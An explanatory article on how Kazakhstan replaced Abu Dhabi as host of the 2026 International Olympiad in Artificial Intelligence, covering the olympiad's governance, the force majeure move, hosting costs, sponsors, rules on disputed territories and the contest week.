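# Kazakhstan as host of the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

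## What the olympiad is and who runs it

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest for school students. In March 2026 it moved its third edition from Abu Dhabi to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. Elena Marinova, who chairs the olympiad's International Board, announced the move in a letter published on 21 March (IOAI, 2026). Bagdat Mussin, who heads the Kazakh programming federation that became the local host, announced that a hosting contract had been signed. The olympiad took place from 2 to 8 August, with about 500 contestants according to Время's *Все восемь участников сборной Казахстана завоевали медали на IOAI 2026* (2026).

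### A science olympiad for machine learning

An international science olympiad is a contest in one subject for secondary-school students. Each country picks a small team through its own competitions and sends it abroad for about a week. The students work on the same problems, and in most subjects they compete for medals as individuals. The International Mathematical Olympiad, which began in 1959, set the pattern for later olympiads in physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. The founders of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) modelled it on the mathematical and informatics olympiads, according to *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025), published by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university sponsored the first two editions of IOAI and expected to host the third. IOAI calls itself the newest international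 science olympiad, but its July 2025 regulations show that it still aspires to match the older ones in number of countries and difficulty.

Under those regulations, a country's selection contest must be open to every resident who goes to school there, and nobody may profit from the entry fees. The contest need not be in AI, since results in informatics, mathematics or linguistics also count. Contestants may be no older than 20 on 1 July of the olympiad year and must still have been at school the previous December. Countries decide the rest themselves. China brought more than 160 finalists to Beijing in 2025 to compete for eight places, according to IOAI's *NOAI China Finals 2025* (2025). In Kazakhstan, 40 pupils took part that year in a national contest called AI Olymp. The organisers invited the top 12 to training camps and planned to form the national team from them, El.kz reported.

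Each country may normally send one team of up to four contestants and an adult leader, who looks after them and usually speaks for the country in meetings. The Board decides each year whether countries may bring a second team. It allowed one for 2026, according to DKNews.kz's *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana*, so Kazakhstan fielded eight students.

IOAI differs from a programming olympiad in its subject. In informatics, a contestant gets an exactly stated problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and writes a program that follows a definite procedure. A grader runs the program on hidden test cases and checks the output. Machine learning suits problems for which nobody can write down the procedure, such as telling a photograph of a wolf from one of a husky. For that problem, the contestant starts with a few thousand labelled photographs and chooses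 a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The computer then trains the model by changing those numbers little by little until the model's answers fit the labels. The jury scores the model on photographs that were not used in training.

Success is a matter of degree. One model might label 84 per cent of a set of photographs correctly and another 91 per cent, whereas a shortest-route problem has a correct answer. A model can also fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data because it has in effect memorised the examples. Contestants therefore need judgement about data as well as coding skill, for instance to notice that all the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow and that the model has learned to recognise snow. MBZUAI lists the fields as language, vision and robotics, and says the organisers wanted to test understanding and creativity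 rather than reward whoever could train the largest model. Two six-hour individual rounds decide the medals, and a team robotics contest has its own awards.

Countries with little olympiad history that have never competed in IOAI can enter through another route, Global AI Talent Empowerment (GAITE), which Marinova initiated and the Board ratified in 2024. Their students get easier versions of the tasks, with extra hints, and compete for separate awards, not IOAI medals. A country may stay in GAITE for at most five years and cannot return after moving up to the standard contest. Yova Kementchedjhieva, an MBZUAI professor who helps set the tasks, called it a gateway for countries "that are not on the AI map". GAITE began in Beijing with 16 participants from four countries. GAITE countries do not need the accreditation required of other newcomers, but without it they have no vote in the olympiad's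 assembly.

### From Burgas to Astana

Marinova, Lora Dineva, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka started IOAI through the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered in Bulgaria in December 2023. The foundation organised the first olympiad, held eight months later in the Bulgarian city of Burgas. That speed is less surprising given the team's background, which included the International Linguistics Olympiad and the European Junior Olympiad in Informatics, according to IOAI's *2024 Organizers*.

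The first olympiad, in Burgas, drew 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, including Kazakhstan. It had a scientific round on machine learning, language and vision, and a practical round on AI and the arts. Medals went to teams. The second olympiad introduced individual medals, as IOAI (2025) noted in its report on the American team, so the format was only a year old when Astana inherited it.

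Beijing National Day School in Beijing hosted that second edition in August 2025, and sources differ on its size. IOAI's *2025 Press release #1* (2025), written before the start, gives 310 students in 80 teams from 63 countries and territories. IOAI's *2025 Press release #2* (2025), from the opening day, gives 77 teams from 61. The 310 students cannot be matched with the 77 teams, because 77 teams of four make at most 308 students. Most likely, the first release counted registrations and a few teams never came. NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) gives 284 contestants. Some of the 77 teams may have been short of members, or this figure may leave out the 16 GAITE entrants. By either country count, the number of countries and territories taking part had roughly doubled within a year. IOAI has announced that the national programme AI Singapore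 and Nanyang Technological University will jointly host the fourth edition in Singapore in July 2027.

The International AI Olympiad (IAIO) is a different contest with nearly the same name as IOAI. Its organiser is the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a UNESCO-affiliated institute in Ljubljana. IRCAI ran the contest there with ACM Slovenia in February 2026 for 98 students from 24 countries, according to its *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). The next edition is due in Vietnam in 2027. IAIO's medals and country counts are separate from IOAI's.

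### Who decides what

The regulations divide the work among five bodies.

- The General Assembly, in which every accredited country has a representative, is formally the highest body; it approves the regulations and elects some of the Board.
- The International Board runs the olympiad, accredits national organisers and chooses the hosts.
- The International Scientific Committee writes the syllabus and the tasks and supplies the core of the jury, with the Board's approval.
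- The LERAI Foundation owns the name and logo, signs the contracts and manages the money.
- The Host Organizing Committee, which the host country sets up, arranges one edition and bears most of its costs.

In the General Assembly, each accredited country has one vote, each Board member two and each LERAI member three. A person with several roles votes only in the role that carries the most votes. The Board has at most eleven seats, three of which the regulations reserve for LERAI. If the same three people represent the foundation in the assembly, the Board and LERAI together have at most 25 votes. There were 130 accredited countries and territories in May 2026, according to the community-meeting notes of IOAI (2026). Even with half of them absent, they would outvote the Board and LERAI by more than two to one.

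The assembly has limited powers. It has no vote on where the olympiad is held, and it can change the regulations only by a two-thirds majority, after a majority of the Board has allowed the proposal to proceed. It elects no more than three of the eleven Board members, and only one seat was open in Astana, according to the June call for nominations (IOAI, 2026). LERAI's three seats have no term limit. Its representatives also settle tied elections, and the foundation may take over the olympiad if the Board stops functioning for three months.

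In practice the founders are still in charge. In April 2026, IOAI's *International Board* listed three of the five initiators as Board members: Marinova, who was chair, Dineva and Dekova. Marinova and Dekova also sat on the committee that oversaw the 2026 Board election, which Marinova also chaired. Their control is understandable in an organisation less than three years old, and it explains how an event for a hundred countries could change hosts by letter in March, without a vote of its members.

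Ali Sharifi-Zarchi of Sharif University of Technology in Iran chairs the Scientific Committee. In April 2026, IOAI's *International Scientific Committee* listed members at universities in Toronto, Bucharest, Warsaw and Singapore, among other places, and at companies such as Amazon. Each host adds its own scientific committee, which prepares and tests the tasks on the local machines under the international committee's supervision. Kementchedjhieva and her MBZUAI colleague Maxim Panov, who both sit on the international committee, recalled that coordinating the two groups was one of the early difficulties in Beijing. No standard procedure existed yet, and every site had its own constraints.

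### The Kazakh federation and its president

The Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan (CPFED) hosted the 2026 olympiad. IOAI describes it on its 2026 page as a "republican public association", which in Kazakhstan means a non-profit membership body that operates nationwide. CPFED uses training and contests to promote competitive programming, the sport of solving algorithmic problems within a time limit.

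The federation has several other names in English-language coverage. Astana Hub, a technology park in the capital, has called it the Kazakhstan Sports Programming Federation, but its account of the opening ceremony (Astana Hub, 2026) uses "Kazakhstan Federation of Sport Programming", as does DKNews.kz's *IOAI 2026*. El.kz calls it the Federation for Competitive Programming. All of these translate one Russian name, Федерация спортивного программирования. *Sportivnoye* literally means "sporting", but *sportivnoye programmirovaniye* is the usual Russian term for competitive programming, so some translators rendered it word for word and others used the English term. Mussin's title also varies, from "Chair" in Marinova's letter to "President" in most Kazakh sources. The letter also thanks the federation's general secretary, Danabek Kaliazhdarov, for his part in the change of host. By June he too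 was on the committee for the Board election.

According to Marinova's letter, the federation had already hosted events including the International Biology Olympiad and the World Finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university students. The Times of Central Asia (2026) also credits it with the ICPC finals and with international science olympiads. This experience matters because the regulations require the head of a Host Organizing Committee to have run contests for secondary-school students, at least at national level.

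The federation also organises Kazakhstan's participation in IOAI, according to Astana Hub, so in August 2026 the body that ran the event also had a team in it. Время reports that the olympiad's general partner, the payments and banking company Kaspi.kz, also works with the federation and helps to prepare the national team. Beijing had a similar overlap, since Yong Mao, who sat on the Board for the 2025 host, also belonged to the organising committee of a national AI olympiad.

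The regulations partly separate the two roles. The international committee is in charge of the tasks, and no one who worked on them or sits on the jury may be a team leader. But the host's scientific committee has to see the tasks before the contest, and one of its members normally joins the jury. A fair contest therefore depends on a few people keeping the tasks secret, as at any olympiad where local staff have to test the problems in advance.

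## How Kazakhstan replaced Abu Dhabi as host

Abu Dhabi had been preparing for up to fifteen months when it lost the olympiad. On 18 December 2024, IOAI (2024) announced that Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates, would host the third olympiad, with MBZUAI as the main host. IOAI had held only one olympiad by then, and the second, in Beijing, was still to come. MBZUAI was already a global sponsor at gold level, one level below Google. The announcement described the university and its courses but did not name other candidates or explain why the Board chose Abu Dhabi.

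IOAI's web page for the event, *2026 United Arab Emirates*, gave the dates as 2 to 8 August 2026. It promoted Abu Dhabi as the world's safest city for eight years in a row, with 80 per cent of the world within an eight-hour flight. The page did not name the ranking behind the safety claim, but such rankings usually compare crime, which has little to do with the risk of war. War broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026.

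Marinova announced the change of host about three weeks later, in the letter that IOAI published on 21 March. She referred to the war only as "recent developments in the Middle East". She wrote that IOAI and MBZUAI had jointly decided to move the olympiad after consulting international advisers, whom she did not name. She presented the move as a precaution, saying that everyone hoped the region would soon be stable but that the contestants' safety came first. Astana would hold the olympiad on the dates planned for Abu Dhabi.

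With nineteen weeks left before the opening, the Board could not wait long to see how the war developed. Teams needed that time to book flights and apply for visas, and the new host needed it even more. The Gulf might have been calm again by August, and the university's preparations would then have been wasted, but moving early was still the better risk for an event that brings schoolchildren from a hundred countries.

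### The force majeure clause

Force majeure is a legal term for events outside anyone's control, such as a war or an earthquake, that prevent people from carrying out an agreement as planned. IOAI put a short clause on it into the regulations of July 2025, so the rule was newer than the award to Abu Dhabi and less than nine months old when the Board moved the olympiad. The clause covers significant health, safety or logistical risks that may affect the event. The host must report such a risk immediately to the Board and the LERAI Foundation, which may then choose among three responses:

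- help the host to manage the situation, if that is feasible;
- move the olympiad to another country;
- hold the contest online.

The clause requires the host to report but gives it no separate say in the response. MBZUAI could still take part through the Board, where the regulations reserve seats for the hosts of the previous edition, the edition in preparation and the two after it. In March 2026 the university was therefore entitled to one of at most eleven votes on whether to take the olympiad away from it. The Board's voting rules do not require a host's representative to abstain.

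The clause has no deadline and no procedure for finding a replacement, and it does not specify who pays for work the first host has already done. It also does not cover disagreements between the Board and the foundation, although the foundation's three Board seats make an open split unlikely.

Marinova did not cite the clause or mention the foundation in her letter. The outcome matches the second option, but she described a joint decision, which gives MBZUAI a larger role than the clause requires. There is some evidence that the separation was amicable, though an outgoing host and an organiser both have reason to call it that. In August 2026, DKNews.kz listed MBZUAI among the olympiad's global partners, alongside Google and the trading firms IMC and Jane Street.

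Marinova did not explain why the Board rejected the other two options. It likely decided against staying in Abu Dhabi because the event would have depended on peace by August, and some teams might have been unable to come even then. She thanked countries that had "shared information about their national policies and guidance", which suggests that some national organisers had already told IOAI about official limits on travel to the Gulf.

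An online contest would have avoided travel, and IOAI's regional olympiads of 2024/2025 were all held online. But the robotics finalists could not have worked with the same real robots from home. Medals would also have been harder to trust, because the organisers would have had to supervise two six-hour rounds in about a hundred countries, in a subject where a chatbot can write much of a contestant's code.

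The clause's three options do not include postponement. In her letter, Marinova made the ability to keep the August dates one of the criteria for choosing a new host.

### The reasons for choosing Astana

The olympiad left Abu Dhabi because of the war. Marinova listed five reasons for moving it to Kazakhstan: safety, easy travel, an experienced local team that was ready to start, government support, and the chance to keep the August dates. She gave details on the first three.

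She relied on foreign governments' travel advice to assess safety. The US State Department rated Kazakhstan Level 1, "Exercise Normal Precautions", the lowest of its four levels. She also cited the British Foreign Office and summarized both by writing that travel to Kazakhstan "is regarded as safe with standard precautions".

Travel advice is reasonable evidence of a host country's safety. Governments write it for their own citizens and have little reason to flatter Kazakhstan, and school authorities and insurers often rely on it when deciding whether a team may go. But it describes conditions at the time of writing. A Level 1 rating in March could not guarantee that Kazakhstan would be safe in August, just as years at the top of a safety ranking had not guaranteed Abu Dhabi's safety. The rating does show that the Board moved the event from a region at war to a country that at least one cautious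 government considered an ordinary destination.

The argument that Kazakhstan was easy to reach was weaker. According to the letter, the country had well-developed transport links, and its visa procedures were online, simple and quick "for most nationalities". Marinova did not list the exceptions, which matter most to an olympiad that wants teams from countries with little olympiad history. She also gave no flight times, which the Abu Dhabi page had used as a selling point. Unlike Astana, Abu Dhabi is a hub for long-distance flights, so many teams probably had a longer journey than they had planned. Some routes to Central Asia also pass through Gulf airports, so teams using them would still have been exposed to disruption from the war.

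The olympiad grew despite these difficulties. The Times of Central Asia reported that the field in Astana was more than 60 per cent larger than the one in Beijing, so the change of host did not drive countries away. IOAI was already expanding, however, so the growth does not show that Astana was easy to reach.

### The local team's record

Marinova wrote that the federation had "recently hosted major international Olympiads such as IChO, IBO, and ICPC World finals". IChO is the International Chemistry Olympiad and IBO the International Biology Olympiad. Experience mattered because a host with four months to prepare has no time to learn how to run an olympiad, but the three claims are not equally sound.

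The best-documented of them is the ICPC finals, which took place in Astana in September 2024. The *Host and Organizers* page on the ICPC website names the federation as a host. Organising these finals was also the most similar to organising IOAI. Teams from many countries write programs under supervision for several hours, on identical machines, and a central system judges their work. However, the contestants are university students, so the organisers do not have to look after hundreds of minors.

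Astana held the biology olympiad, which is for school students, in July 2024. It has practical examinations in laboratories, and like IOAI it requires the host to house, feed and transport teenage teams for a week. If the federation had a leading part in both events, as the letter indicates, it had experience of most of what it would have to do in August 2026.

The letter's mention of the chemistry olympiad appears to be a mistake. From 2022 to 2025 the hosts were China, which ran it remotely, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The federation could not have been involved in an earlier edition, because the idea of founding it arose only in 2022, according to El.kz's *Federation of Competitive Programming* (2026), an interview with the federation's general secretary, Kaliazhdarov. The error barely weakens the case for Astana, since the other two events are the relevant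 ones. But it suggests that nobody checked the letter closely before it went to 124 accredited countries and territories, which is a reason to treat its unsupported statements with some care.

Marinova also left out the federation's experience with the 2025 AI Olymp. Astana Hub reported that the federation had organised it with DSML.KZ, a community of specialists in data analysis and machine learning. With 40 participants, the contest was too small to prepare the federation for the logistics of the international olympiad. But it gave the federation experience of running a machine-learning contest for teenagers, which neither the biology olympiad nor the ICPC finals could offer.

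### Government support and the dates

The letter listed government support as a factor without saying what the government had promised. An olympiad needs state help with visas, security and often money, and a government that acts quickly can save many weeks for a host chosen late. It is unclear whether Kazakhstan's government had made a firm commitment by 21 March.

Its ties with the federation were close. According to ICPC, the federation was set up with the support of the minister for digital development, together with a community of Kazakh IT workers and competitive programming experts. The ministry also supported AI Olymp. El.kz's interview, published 17 days before Marinova's letter, called competitive programming "an instrument of state strategy".

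Mussin himself could reach ministers more easily than most heads of programming federations. Besides leading the federation, he chaired the management board of Kazakhtelecom, the national telecommunications company. He appears in that role on the Prime Minister's website, speaking about a data-centre venture at the signing of AI and digital infrastructure agreements worth $10 billion. In August, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev opened the olympiad himself, The Times of Central Asia reported. His presence confirms that the state backed the event once it was under way, but doesn't show what anyone had offered in March.

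Of the five reasons, keeping the dates is the easiest to verify. IOAI's host page, *Republic of Kazakhstan*, gives the same dates as the Abu Dhabi page, 2 to 8 August, and the olympiad took place that week. Keeping the dates spared national organisers from reworking their training camps and protected contestants who had just finished school and might have started university by the autumn. It also limited the Board's choice to countries that could host that week.

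### The wrestling championships and other moves

United World Wrestling, the sport's international federation, made a similar change two months later. On 22 May 2026, its governing board moved that year's world championships from Manama, Bahrain, to Astana. The federation's *Astana Announced as Replacement Host for 2026 World Championships* attributed the move to the geopolitical situation, particularly the continuing uncertainty and its effect on international travel. The championships would now run from 24 October to 1 November at Astana's Barys Arena.

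The wrestling federation decided almost three months after the war began, and IOAI after about three weeks. But they gave Astana similar notice, 22 weeks for the wrestling and 19 weeks for the olympiad. Both organisations seem to have waited roughly as long as they could while leaving a new host enough time to prepare. If so, the competition dates influenced the timing as much as events in the Gulf did, and the Board's decision in March was less hasty than it looks.

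Hosting experience mattered in both cases. Astana had held the wrestling championships in 2019, with close to 1,000 competitors, and United World Wrestling cited that event when it announced the change. An organisation that must replace a host within months has good reason to choose a city that has already run a similar event successfully, even if a new host might do better with two years to prepare.

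United World Wrestling disclosed more about its procedure. It named the body that made the decision and the day it met, and reported that site visits and inspections had come first. Marinova mentioned "intensive discussions of the available options" but no inspection. The Board may have considered an inspection unnecessary because the city had hosted the ICPC finals 18 months earlier, or it may not have had time for one.

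Two events moved from the Gulf to Astana within nine weeks. This is weak evidence that Kazakhstan was the natural place to move events from the Gulf, because it leaves out those that moved elsewhere, went online or stayed where they were.

Not every such move resulted from the war. The 2029 Asian Winter Games, which the Olympic Council of Asia had first awarded to the planned Saudi mountain resort of Trojena, went to Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, in early February 2026, before the fighting started. Tengrinews' *Almaty to host 2029 Asian Winter Games* cited Almaty's existing venues and its experience with large sporting events, and quoted a statement that hosting such competitions was "of strategic importance for the country". Kazakhstan was therefore already seeking international events when the war created a need for replacement hosts, which helps explain why Astana could accept an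 olympiad at short notice.

### The contract, the candidates and the vote

Mussin announced that the hosting contract had been signed, the state news agency Qazinform reported. The other party was presumably the LERAI Foundation, which signs IOAI's contracts. Mussin's announcement went further than Marinova's letter, in which she wrote that IOAI was still working with Kazakhstan on the next steps and would share details in the coming days and weeks. With a signed contract, teams could book flights with more confidence.

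Neither the price nor the terms of the contract appear to be public. Under the regulations, the foundation passes on up to 80 per cent of the participation fees to the host, which pays the costs on site. A separate document on hosting sets out more detailed requirements. Kazakhstan might have negotiated better terms because the Board needed a country quickly, but a government eager for the event might equally have accepted the usual terms or added money of its own. It is also unclear whether anyone compensated MBZUAI for its work, or teams for flights to Abu Dhabi that they could no longer use.

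The other candidates are unknown too. Marinova's reference to "available options" implies there were some, and she thanked countries and individuals who had offered support, but she did not say whether any had offered to host. Beijing, for example, might have been able to host, since it had run the whole event only seven months earlier. Without a list of bids, outsiders cannot tell whether Astana beat strong competitors or was the first capable city to agree.

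Under the regulations, if all eleven Board seats were filled, six members made a quorum and four votes could have decided the matter, or three if the chair broke a tie. The chair could also have required two-thirds of the whole Board, or eight votes. In urgent cases the chair may hold the vote by email, and Board members must receive the result within three days. These voting rules do not require the Board to publish the result.

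Between the letter of 21 March and 20 April, IOAI's list of announcements has no headline about rival bids, a Board vote or the terms of the contract. Marinova had promised more details at the next community meeting, held on 21 April, so national organisers may have learned more there than the public did. The Board had given no more information about candidates or votes when it chose Abu Dhabi in 2024, even though there was no war then and it had a year and a half to spare.

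## What the host had to provide and how it was prepared in four months

No contract has been published, so the regulations are the best guide to what the Kazakh federation took on. They make the Host Organizing Committee responsible for all local arrangements from when the teams land until they leave. The committee has to find volunteers, keep everyone safe, process registrations, write visa invitations and get local media to cover the event. It also has to bring the highest official it can, such as the head of state or the mayor, to the opening or closing ceremony.

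A host normally has plenty of time to study these duties before accepting them. Under IOAI's published procedure for future hosts, a candidate reads a document of minimum requirements and sends the Board an expression of interest. The Board draws up a shortlist, and further talks and a formal proposal may follow. Kazakhstan had only weeks, so it probably went through a much shorter version of this procedure.

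### Who pays for what

The IOAI regulations divide the costs as follows.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Flights to the host country, visas, insurance | National delegations |
| Accommodation, meals, local transport, social programme | Host |
| Venues, contest equipment, cloud computing | Host |
| Medals, certificates, welcome packages | Host |
| Accommodation for foreign VIPs | Host |
| Jury members' flights | Usually their home institutions, otherwise the host |
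| IOAI's permanent staff and administration | LERAI Foundation |

The host also pays the local costs of up to five jury members. If the Board approves a larger jury, the extra members' institutions have to pay for them.

Delegations pay a participation fee. As a rule, the foundation puts 20 per cent of it into a reserve fund, which leaves the host at most 80 per cent. The host may agree to leave more in the reserve, up to the entire fee.

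Registering a country's first team cost 1,550 euros until the end of January 2026, 2,100 euros from February to April and 2,600 euros in May, according to IOAI's *Registration*. The cheapest period ended seven weeks before the move from Abu Dhabi to Astana, so the first countries to pay were paying for a week in Abu Dhabi. IOAI probably set the prices with that city in mind.

For example, if a first team paid the middle price of 2,100 euros, the host receives at most 80 per cent of it, or 1,680 euros. The fee covers five people for six nights, so this comes to at most 56 euros per person per night. That has to cover a bed, three meals and local transport before anything is left for contest halls, computers or medals.

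Second teams and observers paid much more. By the same calculation, at the middle price, the host would receive up to 93 euros per person per night for a second team and 227 euros for an observer. IOAI seems to treat the first team's fee as subsidised, which fits its stated aim of keeping the olympiad affordable.

Total team fees would still have been modest. IOAI (2026) counted 103 countries and territories and more than 120 teams when registration closed. If 103 first teams and 20 second teams had all paid the middle price, the total would have been 286,300 euros, and the host's share at most about 229,000 euros. Observers' fees would add to this, while financial aid to 40 countries may have reduced it. With about 500 people at the event, the host's share comes to about 460 euros per person for the week.

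Kazakhstan had to find the rest from sponsors, grants or the state. The fees do not show how much it spent. The regulations require the host to manage its money transparently and to report its spending to the foundation and the Board if they ask, but not to publish accounts. The Board gives the General Assembly an annual financial report, though the regulations do not require it to include the host's budget.

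### Nineteen weeks of work

After the olympiad, Mussin said that the organisers had prepared and held it "in just four months", DKNews.kz reported. Marinova's letter came nineteen weeks before the teams arrived, which supports his claim. He credited the support of the head of state first, then government agencies, international partners, the jury, team leaders and volunteers.

The four months cover only the local preparations. Registration had been open since December, and the international committee would have needed to write tasks whichever country hosted. The federation lacked a place to put everyone and people to look after them. Schrijvers (2026) wrote in *Operational Staffing for an IOI Host*, a guide for hosts of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), that hosting takes the coordinated effort of dozens of staff and volunteers. DKNews.kz reported hundreds of volunteers in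 Astana.

The federation settled the main venues first. At the community meeting of 21 April, an online briefing for national organisers, IOAI (2026) named the Kazakh National University of Sports and Alem.ai, the state-backed AI centre. It also gave delegations a link to the government's visa service and promised a detailed agenda soon. Contestants were to eat and write both individual rounds at the university, and leave for the airport from there. The timetables have no daily transfers from a hotel, so most contestants probably slept on or near the campus. Keeping meals and contests in one place meant the federation did not have to move hundreds of teenagers across a city on the mornings of the medal rounds.

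IOAI (2026) announced the day before that meeting that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had granted the olympiad its patronage. UNESCO patronage is a moral endorsement that lets an event use the agency's name, and it does not normally bring money. IOAI also planned a UNESCO lecture on AI ethics for the contestants and a UNESCO-moderated session at Alem.ai, where team leaders would hear about Kazakhstan's AI strategy. The two organisations were also writing an ethics module for the first round of national selections in 2026/2027. The patronage is good evidence that UNESCO considered the olympiad worthwhile, but UNESCO granted it more than three months before the event, so it is not evidence of how well Kazakhstan ran it.

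By the next meeting, on 20 May, the opening ceremony had moved to the QazExpo Congress Center. IOAI did not explain the change in its summary of the meeting, but the federation may have wanted a larger hall or one better suited to a visit by the president. Delegations now had an email address for visa problems, and the organisers offered early arrival and late checkout if the host could confirm them.

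Some accommodation prices were still not set on 30 June, less than five weeks before the teams arrived. IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) listed a working hotel with 54 rooms but "still NO PRICES", with details due within two weeks. Special room requests had no final price either, though the organisers expected it to be under 100 euros per person per night.

This was probably less serious than it looks, because IOAI's summary of 6 July referred to "optional hotel upgrades and special accommodation requests", which suggests that the missing prices were for extras. The fee already covered a standard bed in a double room. But a leader who needed a single room, or whose school had to approve the cost in advance, had little time left. The slides also gave priority to what seem to be rooms for two or three people, so some participants may have had less space than the fee was meant to cover.

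Visas were further along but also unfinished. The organisers had received 125 completed visa forms and asked delegations not to ignore the request. Each form may have covered one traveller, in which case most of the people who needed a visa may still have had to apply, or a whole team, in which case nearly everyone had replied. In March, Marinova had called the procedures simple for most nationalities, but the slides do not show how the others fared.

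One duty was complete, since the organisers had arranged all the jury's tickets. The slides do not specify who paid for them.

From 1 to 15 July, teams worked at home on practice tasks, using the same platform they would use in Astana, which gave the organisers a chance to test it on real users. Teams could send feedback and appeals until 17 July, and a community meeting to review the results was scheduled for 22 July. That left eleven days to fix any problems the students had found. Preparation for the robotics contest began with a separate meeting on 10 July.

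The fee covered meals from dinner on 2 August to breakfast on 8 August. The final timetable on IOAI's host page added an early arrival day on 1 August, with three meals, and lunch and dinner on the day of departure. Teams may have had to pay for the additional nights, but the option to arrive early or leave late was useful for anyone with an awkward flight connection. In May, that option had still depended on the host's agreement.

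### Sponsors and the state

The LERAI Foundation collects IOAI's sponsorship income, directly or through companies it controls. The host may also seek local sponsors, grants and institutional support, if these are compatible with IOAI's values and independence.

Astana Hub (2026) listed thirteen partners. The global partners were Google, Huawei, MBZUAI, the trading firms IMC, Jane Street and HRT, the robot maker Galbot, and DeepInfra, which runs AI models on its servers for other companies. The local partners were Kaspi.kz, Freedom Holding Corp., Documentolog, Higgsfield AI and Astana Hub itself. It is uncertain whether Huawei was a global or a local partner, because DKNews.kz had called it a local sponsor at the start of the week. The difference could matter for the accounts, since a local sponsor is more likely to have reduced Kazakhstan's own bill. Neither list gives amounts.

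Some of the support probably came as equipment or services. Teams programmed Galbot's robots in the robotics contest, and DeepInfra may have provided computing that the host would otherwise have had to buy.

In return, the host must deliver what the sponsorship packages include and pay for the space and technical equipment this requires. The chief executives of Kaspi.kz and Freedom Holding, Mikhail Lomtadze and Timur Turlov, spoke at the opening ceremony, as did Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former president of Google China. The timetable reserved parts of two afternoons for sponsors' activities, and IMC had a chess competition. Sponsors therefore had access to several hundred strong young programmers, some of them a year or two from choosing a university. DKNews.kz also cited this access to explain technology companies' interest.

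The state's contribution is harder to price. Astana Hub named the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, the Ministry of Education and the Astana city administration as supporters. President Tokayev opened the event in front of three ministers and the head of his administration, so the federation fully met its duty to secure high-level attendance. Ministries can also help with visas, police and buildings. If a public university or a state-backed centre lends its halls free of charge, the public bears the cost, but no payment appears in the organisers' budget. Even the federation's complete accounts might therefore understate what Kazakhstan spent.

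### Flags and disputed territories

On 30 June, IOAI's list of 106 registered countries and territories included Russia and Ukraine, Israel, Iran and Palestine, and Serbia and Kosovo. Under the regulations, IOAI takes no position on the political status of any of them, and letting a team take part does not recognise its territory as a state.

The host nevertheless has a say in which territories count as countries. United Nations member states and territories on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories qualify automatically. Any other territory, such as Kosovo, needs the approval of both the Board and the host country. Kazakhstan has long declined to recognise Kosovo as a state. If Kosovo's registration went through, Kazakhstan accepted its team anyway, which the neutrality statement is designed to allow.

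Participants may not express political positions or display political symbols during the competition. For serious or repeated violations, the Board can withhold a team's medals or restrict the country's participation the following year. The regulations do not define a political symbol, but they treat a ban on national flags as an exception, so flags are normally allowed.

The host country may limit another country's participation in "exceptional circumstances", on the advice of its foreign ministry or another competent body. For example, it may make the team compete without its flag or exclude it altogether. The host may also restrict individuals with a verified involvement in extreme or destabilising political activity. It may not turn anyone away because of sex, sexual orientation, religion or culture. That list does not include nationality, which would be hard to reconcile with the power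 to exclude a whole country.

The practical case for this power is that a programming federation cannot bring in a team that its government refuses to admit, and fewer countries could host if IOAI insisted on unconditional access. But the rule leaves students exposed to disputes they have no part in. It does not define exceptional circumstances, require the Board's consent or set a deadline, so a government could exclude a team that has already paid. The move to Astana made this risk more concrete, because in March the decision on every team's admission passed from the Emirati government to the Kazakh one. A country that had expected the Emirates to admit its team could not be sure that Kazakhstan would.

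IOAI had already dealt with a similar problem at its first olympiad, in Burgas in 2024. The regulations' list of participating countries and territories omits Russia but includes a "team Letovo". Letovo is a school in Moscow, so the name was probably a way for Russian students to compete without representing Russia.

Russia appeared under its own name in Astana. DKNews.kz named Artem Gorokhov of Russia as the overall winner. Belarus, which many sports federations have restricted along with Russia since 2022, sent a national team for the first time and won medals, according to *Flawless debut* (2026) by the Belarusian Ministry of Education. Kazakhstan excluded neither country, although a country's name in the results does not show whether its flag was displayed.

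It remains unclear whether Ukraine, Israel, Iran, Palestine and Kosovo all sent teams, and whether Kazakhstan placed limits on any of them. The June list shows only that they had registered. Any team that stayed away might have done so because of a restriction, a visa problem, a cancelled flight, a lack of money or its own objection to another team.

### How the week ran

IOAI published two timetables for the week, which differ in several details. The opening ceremony on 3 August begins at 11:00 in IOAI's *Schedule* and at 12:00 on the host page. The venue for an outing to a comic convention is the Astana Arena in one version and the Barys Arena in the other. Both timetables are plans, and it is unclear which one the organisers followed.

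Both plans made the opening day very long. In the host page's schedule, contestants began a mandatory practice round at 07:00, took buses to the Congress Center for the ceremony, and returned for a five-hour team contest that ended at 20:00. The first medal round started at 09:00 the next morning. Moving the ceremony away from the university made the day harder, because the organisers allowed 90 minutes for the outbound trip alone.

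The olympiad's official language is English, and team leaders who wanted the tasks in another language translated them just before each individual round. According to the host page, translation ran from 05:00 to 08:00, and the leaders then stayed in quarantine until 09:30, half an hour into the contest, so that they could not pass anything to their students. The other timetable has no quarantine, but its translation session lasted until the contest began, which had much the same effect.

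Contestants had more time to appeal their results in the first individual round than in the second. According to the *Schedule*, they could appeal first-round results for 28 hours, from 15:00 on 4 August until 19:00 the next day. For the second round they had six hours, until 21:00 on 6 August, because the awards ceremony was due the next afternoon. The jury also held a debriefing after each round. The first ended 22 hours before the appeal deadline, but the second was due to end at 21:00, the deadline itself, so a contestant who learned there of a possible scoring error had almost no time to appeal. The jury then planned to hear second-round appeals in person until midnight. It is unclear how many appeals the jury received or upheld.

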